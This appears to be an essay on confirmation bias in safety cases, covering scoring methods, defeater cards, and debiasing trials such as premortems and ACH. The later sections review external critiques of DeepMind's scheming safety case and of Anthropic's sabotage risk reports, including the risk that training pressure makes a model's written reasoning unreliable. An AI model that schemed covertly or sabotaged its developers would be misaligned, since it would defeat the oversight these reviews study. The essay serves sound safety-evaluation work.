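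The inventors of the technique rejected an argument whose uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the system still looks acceptable, although nobody has shown that the 20th hazard is under control. The inventors hoped to reduce confirmation bias by asking analysts to judge insufficiency as well as sufficiency. This might well help an analyst notice a bad proof, but her doubt is then hard to see in the average.

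The average also depends on how the author divides the hazards. If she had listed the 19 hazards with good proofs as a single hazard, the same formula would give (0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3, or 0.555. Splitting one well-controlled hazard into many raises the score, just as adding easy doubts does.

Another counterexample closely resembles the claim about the programmers. One technique judges a hazard log partly by asking whether there are records of attendance at hazard workshops and information on the participants' competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long history of hopeless incompetence who worked independently and had attended their training. The analyst could truthfully answer yes to every question, because a record of incompetence is information on competence. The technique would then give very high confidence in the engineers' hazard log.

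A third technique was barely sensitive to whether the hazard analysis was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in its completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%, so an author who had missed most of the hazards would get nearly the same result.

Graydon and Holloway accept that extreme cases may be rare and that the techniques may usually give good answers, but say it would take studies of typical analysts and typical arguments to show this. The inventors had offered little such evidence. One team had tested its technique on 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. Three techniques had no counterexample, but none of them had passed a serious test. Two had no worked example to repeat, and the example for the third, a Bayesian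 network method by Hobbs and a colleague, was unsuitable for making plausible changes.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in independent sub-claims instead of averaging it. If an argument needs 20 claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the result is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If one claim's chance falls to 5%, the result falls to about 4%, because high confidence in the other 19 doesn't make up for it. This is a large improvement over averaging, but the argument's author may still supply the 99% figures, and the calculation leaves out any hazard she didn't think of.

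### A card for each doubt

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording each doubt. They derived 16 criteria for good records from 46 papers and their own experience, and arranged the form under six questions. For the doubt about the course, a card might contain:

- What? The records do not show that the programmers know the kettle's language.
- Why? Mistakes in the software could stop it switching off a dry kettle.
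- Who? An outside software engineer raised the doubt.
- When? During the review before production, and again whenever new programmers join.
- Where? In the software that controls the heating element.
- How? Give the programmers a practical test, and record any risk that remains.

Gohar and colleagues complain that some published doubts amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". A card requires the author to be more specific. It also records why somebody dismissed a doubt, and the background of whoever raised it. A reviewer who saw that the author's own team had raised every doubt would have a reason to look for more doubts.

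Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on a drone and on a molecular program, which uses DNA to carry out logical steps. The drone card concerned a system for avoiding other aircraft, whose designers had assumed that combining several sensors would make it more reliable. But badly calibrated sensors could make the errors worse. The card records that the problem could not be fixed on every type of drone and that some risk remained. These examples show that people can fill in the cards usefully, but Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested them with other users.

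Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which someone leaves out or misclassifies doubts, or includes only convenient ones, to make a safety case look robust. The cards do not prevent this, because a company can fill in 50 excellent cards about trivial doubts. They suggest outside assessors, rules for judging whether a set of doubts is complete, and software that finds doubts in system logs and records of past failures. All of these would give the safety case's author less control over the list of doubts.

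### Doubts from language models

A language model could also generate doubts that the author would rather not raise. Gohar and colleagues cite two projects from 2024 in which models generated defeaters and people reviewed them. They also cite research on using models to review finished safety cases, including the study by Yu and colleagues. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so those two projects are a poor guide to what current models can do.

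Comparing a model's doubts about a safety case with a list that experts have already written shows whether the model can reproduce known doubts, but not whether it can find ones the experts missed. Planting serious flaws in a safety case and checking whether the model finds them would be a better test. Researchers should also count the irrelevant doubts, because a model that raises every doubt imaginable will find most of the flaws but produce a list that takes a long time to check.

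Long lists of doubts also make it easier to inflate a score, and an author could run the model several times and submit only the list with the mildest doubts. A reviewer could prevent this by running the model herself and choosing which doubts the author must answer.

The reviewer would also have to decide what to give the model. If she gives it only the safety case, it can flag the question of whether the training course covered the right language, but somebody has to find the course outline to answer it. If she adds the company's bug reports and failed tests, it can search them for counter-evidence that the safety case omits. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording which automated tools people used, because a model's training can bias it.

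## Field reports of authors and reviewers who argued the opposite

Some engineers and outside reviewers have tried arguing that real systems are unsafe. Engineers at BlackBerry QNX looked for faults in a safety case that their own company was writing. Outsiders have challenged documents in which Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their AI models were very unlikely to cause a disaster. These efforts give some idea of what people find this way and how long it takes, though none was an experiment.

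### Six approved cases and a different question

QNX makes an operating system for cars, trains, medical devices and other products. According to Hobbs, the company wrote six assurance cases for it between 2010 and 2016, each in GSN and again as a Bayesian belief network. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, QNX switched to eliminative argumentation. Its engineers looked for reasons to doubt the system's safety and in doing so found more than twenty problems that the company had missed.

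One problem concerned static analysis, in which a tool checks code for likely mistakes without running it. QNX's programmers had to publish the tool's results whenever they submitted a change for review. While preparing the earlier cases, QNX had always asked whether programmers followed this rule. They said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported them.

In 2018, QNX asked instead whether anyone could think of a time when programmers had not followed the rule. Some said it had bothered them for a while that when a reviewer asked for corrections to a change, programmers didn't always publish new results for the corrected version, though they always published results for the first version.

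The programmers had answered the old question fairly, because they did generally follow the rule. Hobbs says they would have reported a serious safety problem but had no real way to report a nagging worry. The random audit could easily have missed the exceptions. If 3% of reviews lacked some results, an audit of 20 would find nothing wrong 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A programmer who remembers one such review only has to be asked about it. Perkins and his colleagues had found much the same thing when they explicitly asked people for reasons against their own views.

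QNX also sends customers a document about bugs that could affect safety. Its engineers deliberately doubted that the document was complete, accurate and on time, and found that it was sometimes late. They then questioned the tests in which QNX introduces errors into the core of the operating system, and could not rule out that these errors differed from the random ones that occur in real use. QNX began to track whether the document was on time and to make the tests more realistic.

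The company fixed some of the problems immediately. For others, which required changes to its procedures, it sent thirteen concession requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it isn't fully following part of a standard and proposes a plan to fix this. The requests are good evidence that the problems were real, since a company has little reason to admit to problems it doesn't have.

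### What else could explain the QNX result

This is the company's own account, by an engineer who favours the method, and there was no control group. QNX's engineers had two more years of experience than in 2016, and the product had probably changed, so an ordinary safety case might also have revealed new problems in 2018. Hobbs doesn't report how many problems the six earlier cases revealed, or how long the twenty problems had existed. If programmers started skipping the static analysis results only in 2017, for example, the earlier authors had not missed that problem.

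Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes, although they didn't. An auditor checking compliance with a prescriptive standard could also ask programmers when they last broke a rule. The QNX result therefore supports asking people about failures, but it doesn't show that this requires a safety case.

Hobbs describes another precaution in his Embedded interview. Before its engineers look for evidence, QNX shows the argument to everyone with an interest in it and asks whether they would be convinced if the evidence existed. This makes it harder to design an argument around whatever favourable evidence is available, but the engineers could still search for evidence in a biased way.

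### Six outsiders and DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model with such goals could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argued from test results that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

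Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from Leveson, so her advice was useful for reviewing a safety case as well as for replacing one. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped invent, so he was not a neutral judge of how well it worked.

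Some of the reviewers' objections were about what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Test results that justify letting a small research team use a model may not justify connecting it to services that billions of people rely on.

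Other objections concerned the evidence. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees. They offered two counterexamples:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
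- In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike failure is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't count as one. Both events were also accidents, so they are weaker evidence about what somebody could do deliberately.

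The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. They rated each claim by testing it against its opposite, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but considered numerical estimates too subjective to report. The two people who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence carefully, but the ratings were "not directly useful".

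The team also wrote three counter-cases. They argued that DeepMind could not use these tests to show that a dangerous ability was absent, that it relied too heavily on human oversight it had not specified, and that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation and procedures behind it.

### How much the counter-cases added

Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the concerns the team later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of them. Barrett and colleagues don't identify which objections, if any, came only from the counter-cases, so a company can't tell from their account whether a few days of independent reading would provide most of the benefit.

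The team also lost some good points during the structured work. One early concern was that DeepMind treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it partially. The team noticed at the end that nobody had followed this up.

Barrett and colleagues also praised DeepMind for presenting its safety case clearly, designing thoughtful tests, publishing them for others to use and being unusually open about possible objections. They considered the gaps typical of the field.

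The reviewers could not determine whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had intended it only as research. This affects how much weight their criticisms deserve, because they applied the standards for a deployment decision. A missing hazard analysis is a serious fault in a document used to approve a product, but a much smaller one in a research paper. DeepMind may also have had relevant documents that it didn't publish. Its only involvement in the review was to clarify its main claim at the start and to have a chance to comment on a draft near the end. With closer contact, the reviewers might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

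### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. METR's reviewers graded each claim instead of trying to prove the opposite, but they could question the company and read confidential material.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's current models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, the final version of the review listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new.

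Anthropic had told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to why the model acts as it does. The most useful discovery came when METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentations by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one when it published the review.

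In 2026, METR reviewed two reports on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Both relied heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three employees had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none still held that view. Some may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic said. But it contacted only the people who had given worrying answers, so the follow-up could make the model look less capable but not more.

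METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems. Anthropic had told respondents that the survey was one of its main ways of ruling a high level of capability in or out, and had said that one table of questions covered abilities "we don't expect to see". The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

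These are some of the clearest signs of one-sided checking in any published safety argument, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are reasonable evidence about the model's ability, since users would probably have noticed if it could do a researcher's whole job. They are much weaker evidence about rare misbehaviour, just as the Nimrod's 30 years of service were weak evidence about rare fires.

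### Who can publish the objections

Anthropic had the right to veto both 2026 reviews but didn't use it. The only change METR reports making because of Anthropic's checks was to reword one minor issue. METR could also say publicly that it was conducting the reviews, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies and did not need their approval, but METR warns that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability. Outside review also remains partly voluntary. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but had not.

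### What insiders and outsiders notice

| | QNX | DeepMind's safety case | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised objections | The company's engineers | Six outsiders | METR |
| What they could see | The company's own records and colleagues | Published documents | Published and confidential documents, and answers to questions |
| Time | Unknown | About four person-months | Three to ten weeks for each review |
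| Typical objection | Programmers sometimes skip a step | The main claim is unclear | The survey is weak evidence |
| Known result | Repairs and thirteen concession requests | None | Revised reports |

QNX's engineers knew about problems that no outsider could have found in a published safety case, and the company only had to ask them the right question. QNX says the new method also reduced its work, because it no longer had to write a second version of each case. But none of the examples Hobbs gives challenges the main claim or what QNX meant by "safe".

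Outsiders are more likely to question such things because they don't share the company's assumptions. A kettle factory employee may know that the night shift sometimes skips the boil-dry test, but a stranger may ask whether "a home kitchen" includes one with a toddler who can reach the cord. METR's follow-up about training suggests that outsiders can also get insiders to share what they know, if the company lets outsiders ask questions.

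### Why a longer list of objections is not proof of safety

The number of objections depends on both how many faults a system has and how hard people look for them. Suppose a cheap kettle has 40 faults and its engineers find half of them, while an expensive kettle has 20 and its engineers find them all. Both teams list 20 faults, but once those are fixed, the cheap kettle still has 20 and the expensive one has none.

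Some objections apply to almost every system, so they are weak evidence that any particular one is dangerous. The complaint that DeepMind tested its product but gave no evidence about its organisation may be one of these, if such gaps are typical of the field.

A company can also answer an objection without changing the system. METR dropped its complaint about the missing survey answer from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. The correction would make the report more accurate but would not change how safe the model is. QNX, by contrast, changed how it tested its software. QNX could check whether such changes made the product safer by comparing the rate of safety-related bugs that customers reported before and after 2018, allowing for changes in how many people used the system and how often they reported bugs.

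## Trials of techniques meant to counter the bias

QNX's search for doubts had no control group, but psychologists have run controlled trials of similar techniques, mostly with students and intelligence analysts. None of these trials involved writing or reviewing a safety case. In some, researchers counted the objections people raised, and in others they checked whether people judged the evidence better, which matters more to someone deciding whether a system is safe.

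### Considering the opposite

The simplest technique is to ask people what they would think if the evidence had come out the other way. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Telling some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did little to stop them finding more fault with research that contradicted their views. It worked much better to have others ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

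The second experiment tested how people search for evidence. Participants chose questions to ask a stranger to find out whether the stranger had a certain personality trait, such as being outgoing. They chose less one-sided questions if they had first read material that drew their attention to the opposite trait. Asking participants to be fair was again less effective, probably because most people already think they are being fair.

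A safety reviewer could use the first instruction whenever she reads a favourable result. Suppose a kettle's cut-out passes a boil-dry trial in which the thermometer gave some odd readings. If she would have blamed the thermometer had the cut-out failed, she should be just as suspicious of it when the cut-out passes.

The technique also reduces anchoring, the tendency to make an estimate too close to a figure one has already heard. In Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer's *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), experts were less influenced by a suggested figure when they first listed arguments against it. A reviewer could list arguments against the author's estimate of how often the cut-out will fail, or make her own estimate before reading the author's.

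Some of the best evidence comes from Babcock's lawsuit experiment, where having participants list the weaknesses in their own case brought the two sides' predictions much closer together. But considering the opposite works best on evidence the reviewer already has. She can ask what she would have thought if a test had failed, but this won't help her notice that nobody tested what happens when a lid falls off. It also helps little against an author who has deliberately hidden a failure.

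### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) makes people consider more than one explanation for every item of evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it for intelligence analysts, and the American and British governments have included it in their handbooks. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, from +2 (very well) to −2 (very badly), and sets aside items that don't help her choose. She then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

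Here is an invented example for a boiler's relief valve, which must open quickly enough to keep the pressure below a limit. The percentages show how likely each item would be if the hypothesis were true.

| Evidence | The valve is adequate | The valve is inadequate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's paperwork is complete | +1 (95%) | +1 (95%) | 1.0 |
| Nobody has been hurt in five years | +1 (99%) | +1 (90%) | 1.1 |
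| The valve opened on time in a workshop test | +2 (95%) | −1 (38%) | 2.5 |
| Pressure went over the limit in an emergency shutdown | −2 (5%) | +2 (50%) | 0.1 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 | |

The paperwork has no weight because it would probably be complete whether or not the valve was adequate. Ten more certificates of the same kind would not change the result, though in an ordinary safety argument they could look like ten reasons to trust the valve.

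ACH ranks "inadequate" first here, but its scoring is crude. If the author listed the workshop test as three separate tests, the inadequate valve's total would become −3 and the ranking would reverse, even if all three only repeated the same check. ACH also ignores what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose 90% of valves of this design are adequate, so the starting odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the four likelihood ratios gives

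9 × 1.0 × 1.1 × 2.5 × 0.1 ≈ 2.5

The valve still has about a 71% chance of being adequate, so ACH has ranked the less likely hypothesis first. But nobody should run a boiler with a 29% chance of an inadequate valve. A safety reviewer needs to know how likely the danger is, which she can't learn from a ranking.

### A battleship explosion

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested ACH on 24 employees of a research company. Participants considered three possible explanations for a 1989 gun turret explosion that killed 47 sailors on the American battleship Iowa: a crewman had rammed bags of powder in too hard, static electricity had ignited them, or the gun captain had hidden a device among them. Other researchers usually cite the later journal version, by Lehner and colleagues (2008).

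The participants received 60 items of evidence in four batches. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely they thought each one was. Half of the participants used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The researchers then checked whether people rated new evidence more generously when it supported an explanation they already favoured.

Participants misread whether an item of evidence supported or contradicted an explanation in only 14 of 984 ratings. Mostly, they gave supporting evidence too much weight. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their ratings of later evidence for it was 0.28 with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and 0.36 without it, which is not a significant difference.

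ACH seemed to help people who had never worked as analysts, among whom the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, which was again not a significant difference. The improvement for inexperienced people comes from comparing seven people with five. The statistical test treated nine observations from each person as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The ACH users also rated each item of evidence as they read it, while the others rated the evidence at the end.

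Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the researchers couldn't score anyone's conclusion as right or wrong. They thought the evidence they had selected favoured static electricity by the end, but on average both groups still favoured the ramming explanation.

### Fifty British analysts

The task in a later trial did have a correct answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to use ACH, after half a day's training, or to use any method they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

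| | With ACH | With their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished between tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

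ACH led analysts to do more of the things that should reduce bias, but their answers were no better. One reason may be that fewer of them used the population shares, which ACH has no step for. They had also been taught to judge the tribes solely by the evidence against them, but only five of the 25 did so, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. This was arguably better than following the rule, since evidence in favour of a hypothesis matters too.

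The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The difference in correct answers was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −24 to +29. But *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities the same analysts gave and also found no sign of a benefit. The ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate.

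The analysts using their own methods also showed little of the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of the 20 whose approach the researchers could classify, only four relied entirely on supporting evidence. Because there was so little bias to correct, the trial's result may not apply to an author who has spent years on a design and wants it approved.

### Other trials of ACH

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) taught to Britain's intelligence agencies, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. According to a reader's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, her participants were seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students at King's College London. ACH made no significant difference to confirmation bias. A trial of this size would detect a medium-sized effect less than half the time,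 so the result by itself is weak evidence that ACH doesn't reduce the bias.

Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case in which a suspect appeared to be guilty. The students mostly asked questions that could help clear the suspect, whether or not they had been trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and only about a third of those trained said they had used its table. ACH also made no significant difference in Otzipka and Volbert's study.

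Several trials of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) had null or mixed results, so there is little reason to expect it to make a safety review much more accurate. A reviewer can still ask its most helpful question, which is whether the evidence would look different if the system were unsafe, without adding up ratings of the evidence. Dhami and colleagues suggest other methods that have done better in experiments. For example, people's probability estimates improved when the question mentioned both possibilities, such as how likely a valve is to be adequate rather than inadequate. In another experiment, a single session of a video game that measured players' bias and gave them personal feedback reduced the bias for at least two months.

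### Imagining that the system has failed

All these techniques start with evidence already collected. A premortem is meant to help people think of new problems. The leader tells the team to imagine that a plan has failed, and everyone writes down reasons why before discussing them. For the kettle, the leader might say that two years after the launch, one has burned down a house. Nobody has to argue about whether a fire is likely, and an engineer can mention a worry without seeming disloyal. QNX's question about when programmers had broken a rule worked in a similar way.

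In *Back to the future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, varying whether each event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain. People gave longer explanations with more specific incidents when an event was certain, but whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. Supporters of the premortem often say that it makes people 30% better at predicting problems, a claim that refers to this study. Collins, in *The premortem*, quotes a version of the claim, that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

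These experiments measured what kind of explanations people gave, so they don't support the word "correctly". Someone who gives 13 reasons instead of 10 has produced 30% more, but all three extra reasons could be wrong. The experiments do suggest that it helps for the leader of a premortem to say that the kettle definitely caught fire, not that it might.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages, alone or alongside its advantages. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

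Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and even then it doesn't help them tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose 80% of systems are safe and a reviewer is 90% confident in every one of them. We can score her by the average squared difference between her confidence and the truth, counting a safe system as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. Her score, where lower is better, is

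0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17

If a premortem lowers her confidence to 70% for every system, her score is

0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.17

She has become less confident but no more accurate. If the premortem instead left her 90% confident in the safe systems and reduced her confidence in the unsafe ones to 50%, her score would be about 0.06. The flu experiment couldn't show which of these had happened, because it used one plan and nobody knew whether it would work.

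Having more objections also doesn't guarantee that a team will act on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams during a year-long project to make a computer game. In their premortems, the teams thought of an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. One common worry was that the game was too complicated, for example because it had too many levels, but few teams simplified their designs. A safety team could similarly list many ways the kettle might start a fire and then write a reassuring reply to each one.

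EFCOG, a group of contractors that work for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly recommended the technique for identifying risks. But the premortems were of projects, which can fail by running late as well as by injuring people, and the review was not a controlled trial.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

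A team can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its preferred conclusion. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* reports that in earlier research, groups performed better with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's advice without a debate. Groups also performed better with dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions, much as Bloomfield and Rushby's second team would build a counter-case. Schwenk's 1990 review, cited by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that individuals made better judgments after exposure to a devil's advocate.

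The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters if a critic believes what she argues. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Participants believed they were discussing with three other people how much compensation someone should receive, but the other people's arguments had been written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that it should be low. In some groups, the third argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical in both cases.

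Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, while sincere dissent encouraged participants to consider other possibilities. If safety engineers react the same way, appointing a critic could leave them with more arguments for a conclusion they had already reached.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the position she was arguing and that another disagreed with it, but did not know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three, including the advocate who believed what she was saying. Participants may have found it easier to dismiss an advocate's objections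 because they knew she had been told to raise them.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. But Nemeth and her colleagues measured people's thoughts and solutions, so their experiments don't show how often a sincere dissenter leads a group to the right answer to a question such as whether a kettle is safe.

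A small study that Dhami and colleagues review also suggests that real differences of opinion help. Nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. A company could therefore ask who already doubts that the kettle is safe before it appoints somebody to pretend to doubt it. It may have to look outside the project, because people with doubts may already have left it.

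### Choosing a technique for a safety review

The table ranks the four techniques by how strong the evidence is that they improve judgment.

| Technique | Does it produce more objections? | Does it improve judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Yes, when people list weaknesses | Less bias in several experiments, including one with experts |
| Devil's advocate | A sincere dissenter produces more new ideas | Better than no critic in reviews of the research |
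| Premortem | Probably, though the 30% figure is not a measure of accuracy | It lowers confidence, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy |
| ACH | Few trials measured this | No reliable benefit, and sometimes worse |

Considering the opposite ranks first and using a devil's advocate second, though this order is debatable. Schwenk combined many experiments on devil's advocates, but most of those experiments compared having a critic with having none. Considering the opposite ranks higher because researchers have also tested it against a plea to be fair, and because it has reduced bias in several different tasks.

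A reviewer shouldn't choose a technique only by rank, because the techniques address different problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kettle has ten serious flaws. Its safety case contains evidence of six, which the author has explained away, and doesn't mention the other four. If considering the opposite reveals half the flaws that have evidence, it finds three. If a premortem reveals half the unmentioned flaws and none of the others, it finds two. The premortem finds fewer flaws, but without it the reviewer would have missed all four unmentioned ones.

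The order of the techniques also matters. She could hold the premortem before anyone on her team reads the safety case, for the same reason that a fingerprint examiner should study the trace before seeing the suspect's print. She could then consider the opposite as she reads each test result, and ask someone with real doubts about the kettle to read the author's replies. For each problem the team raised in the premortem, she should record whether it led to a test, a design change or only a new paragraph in the safety case.
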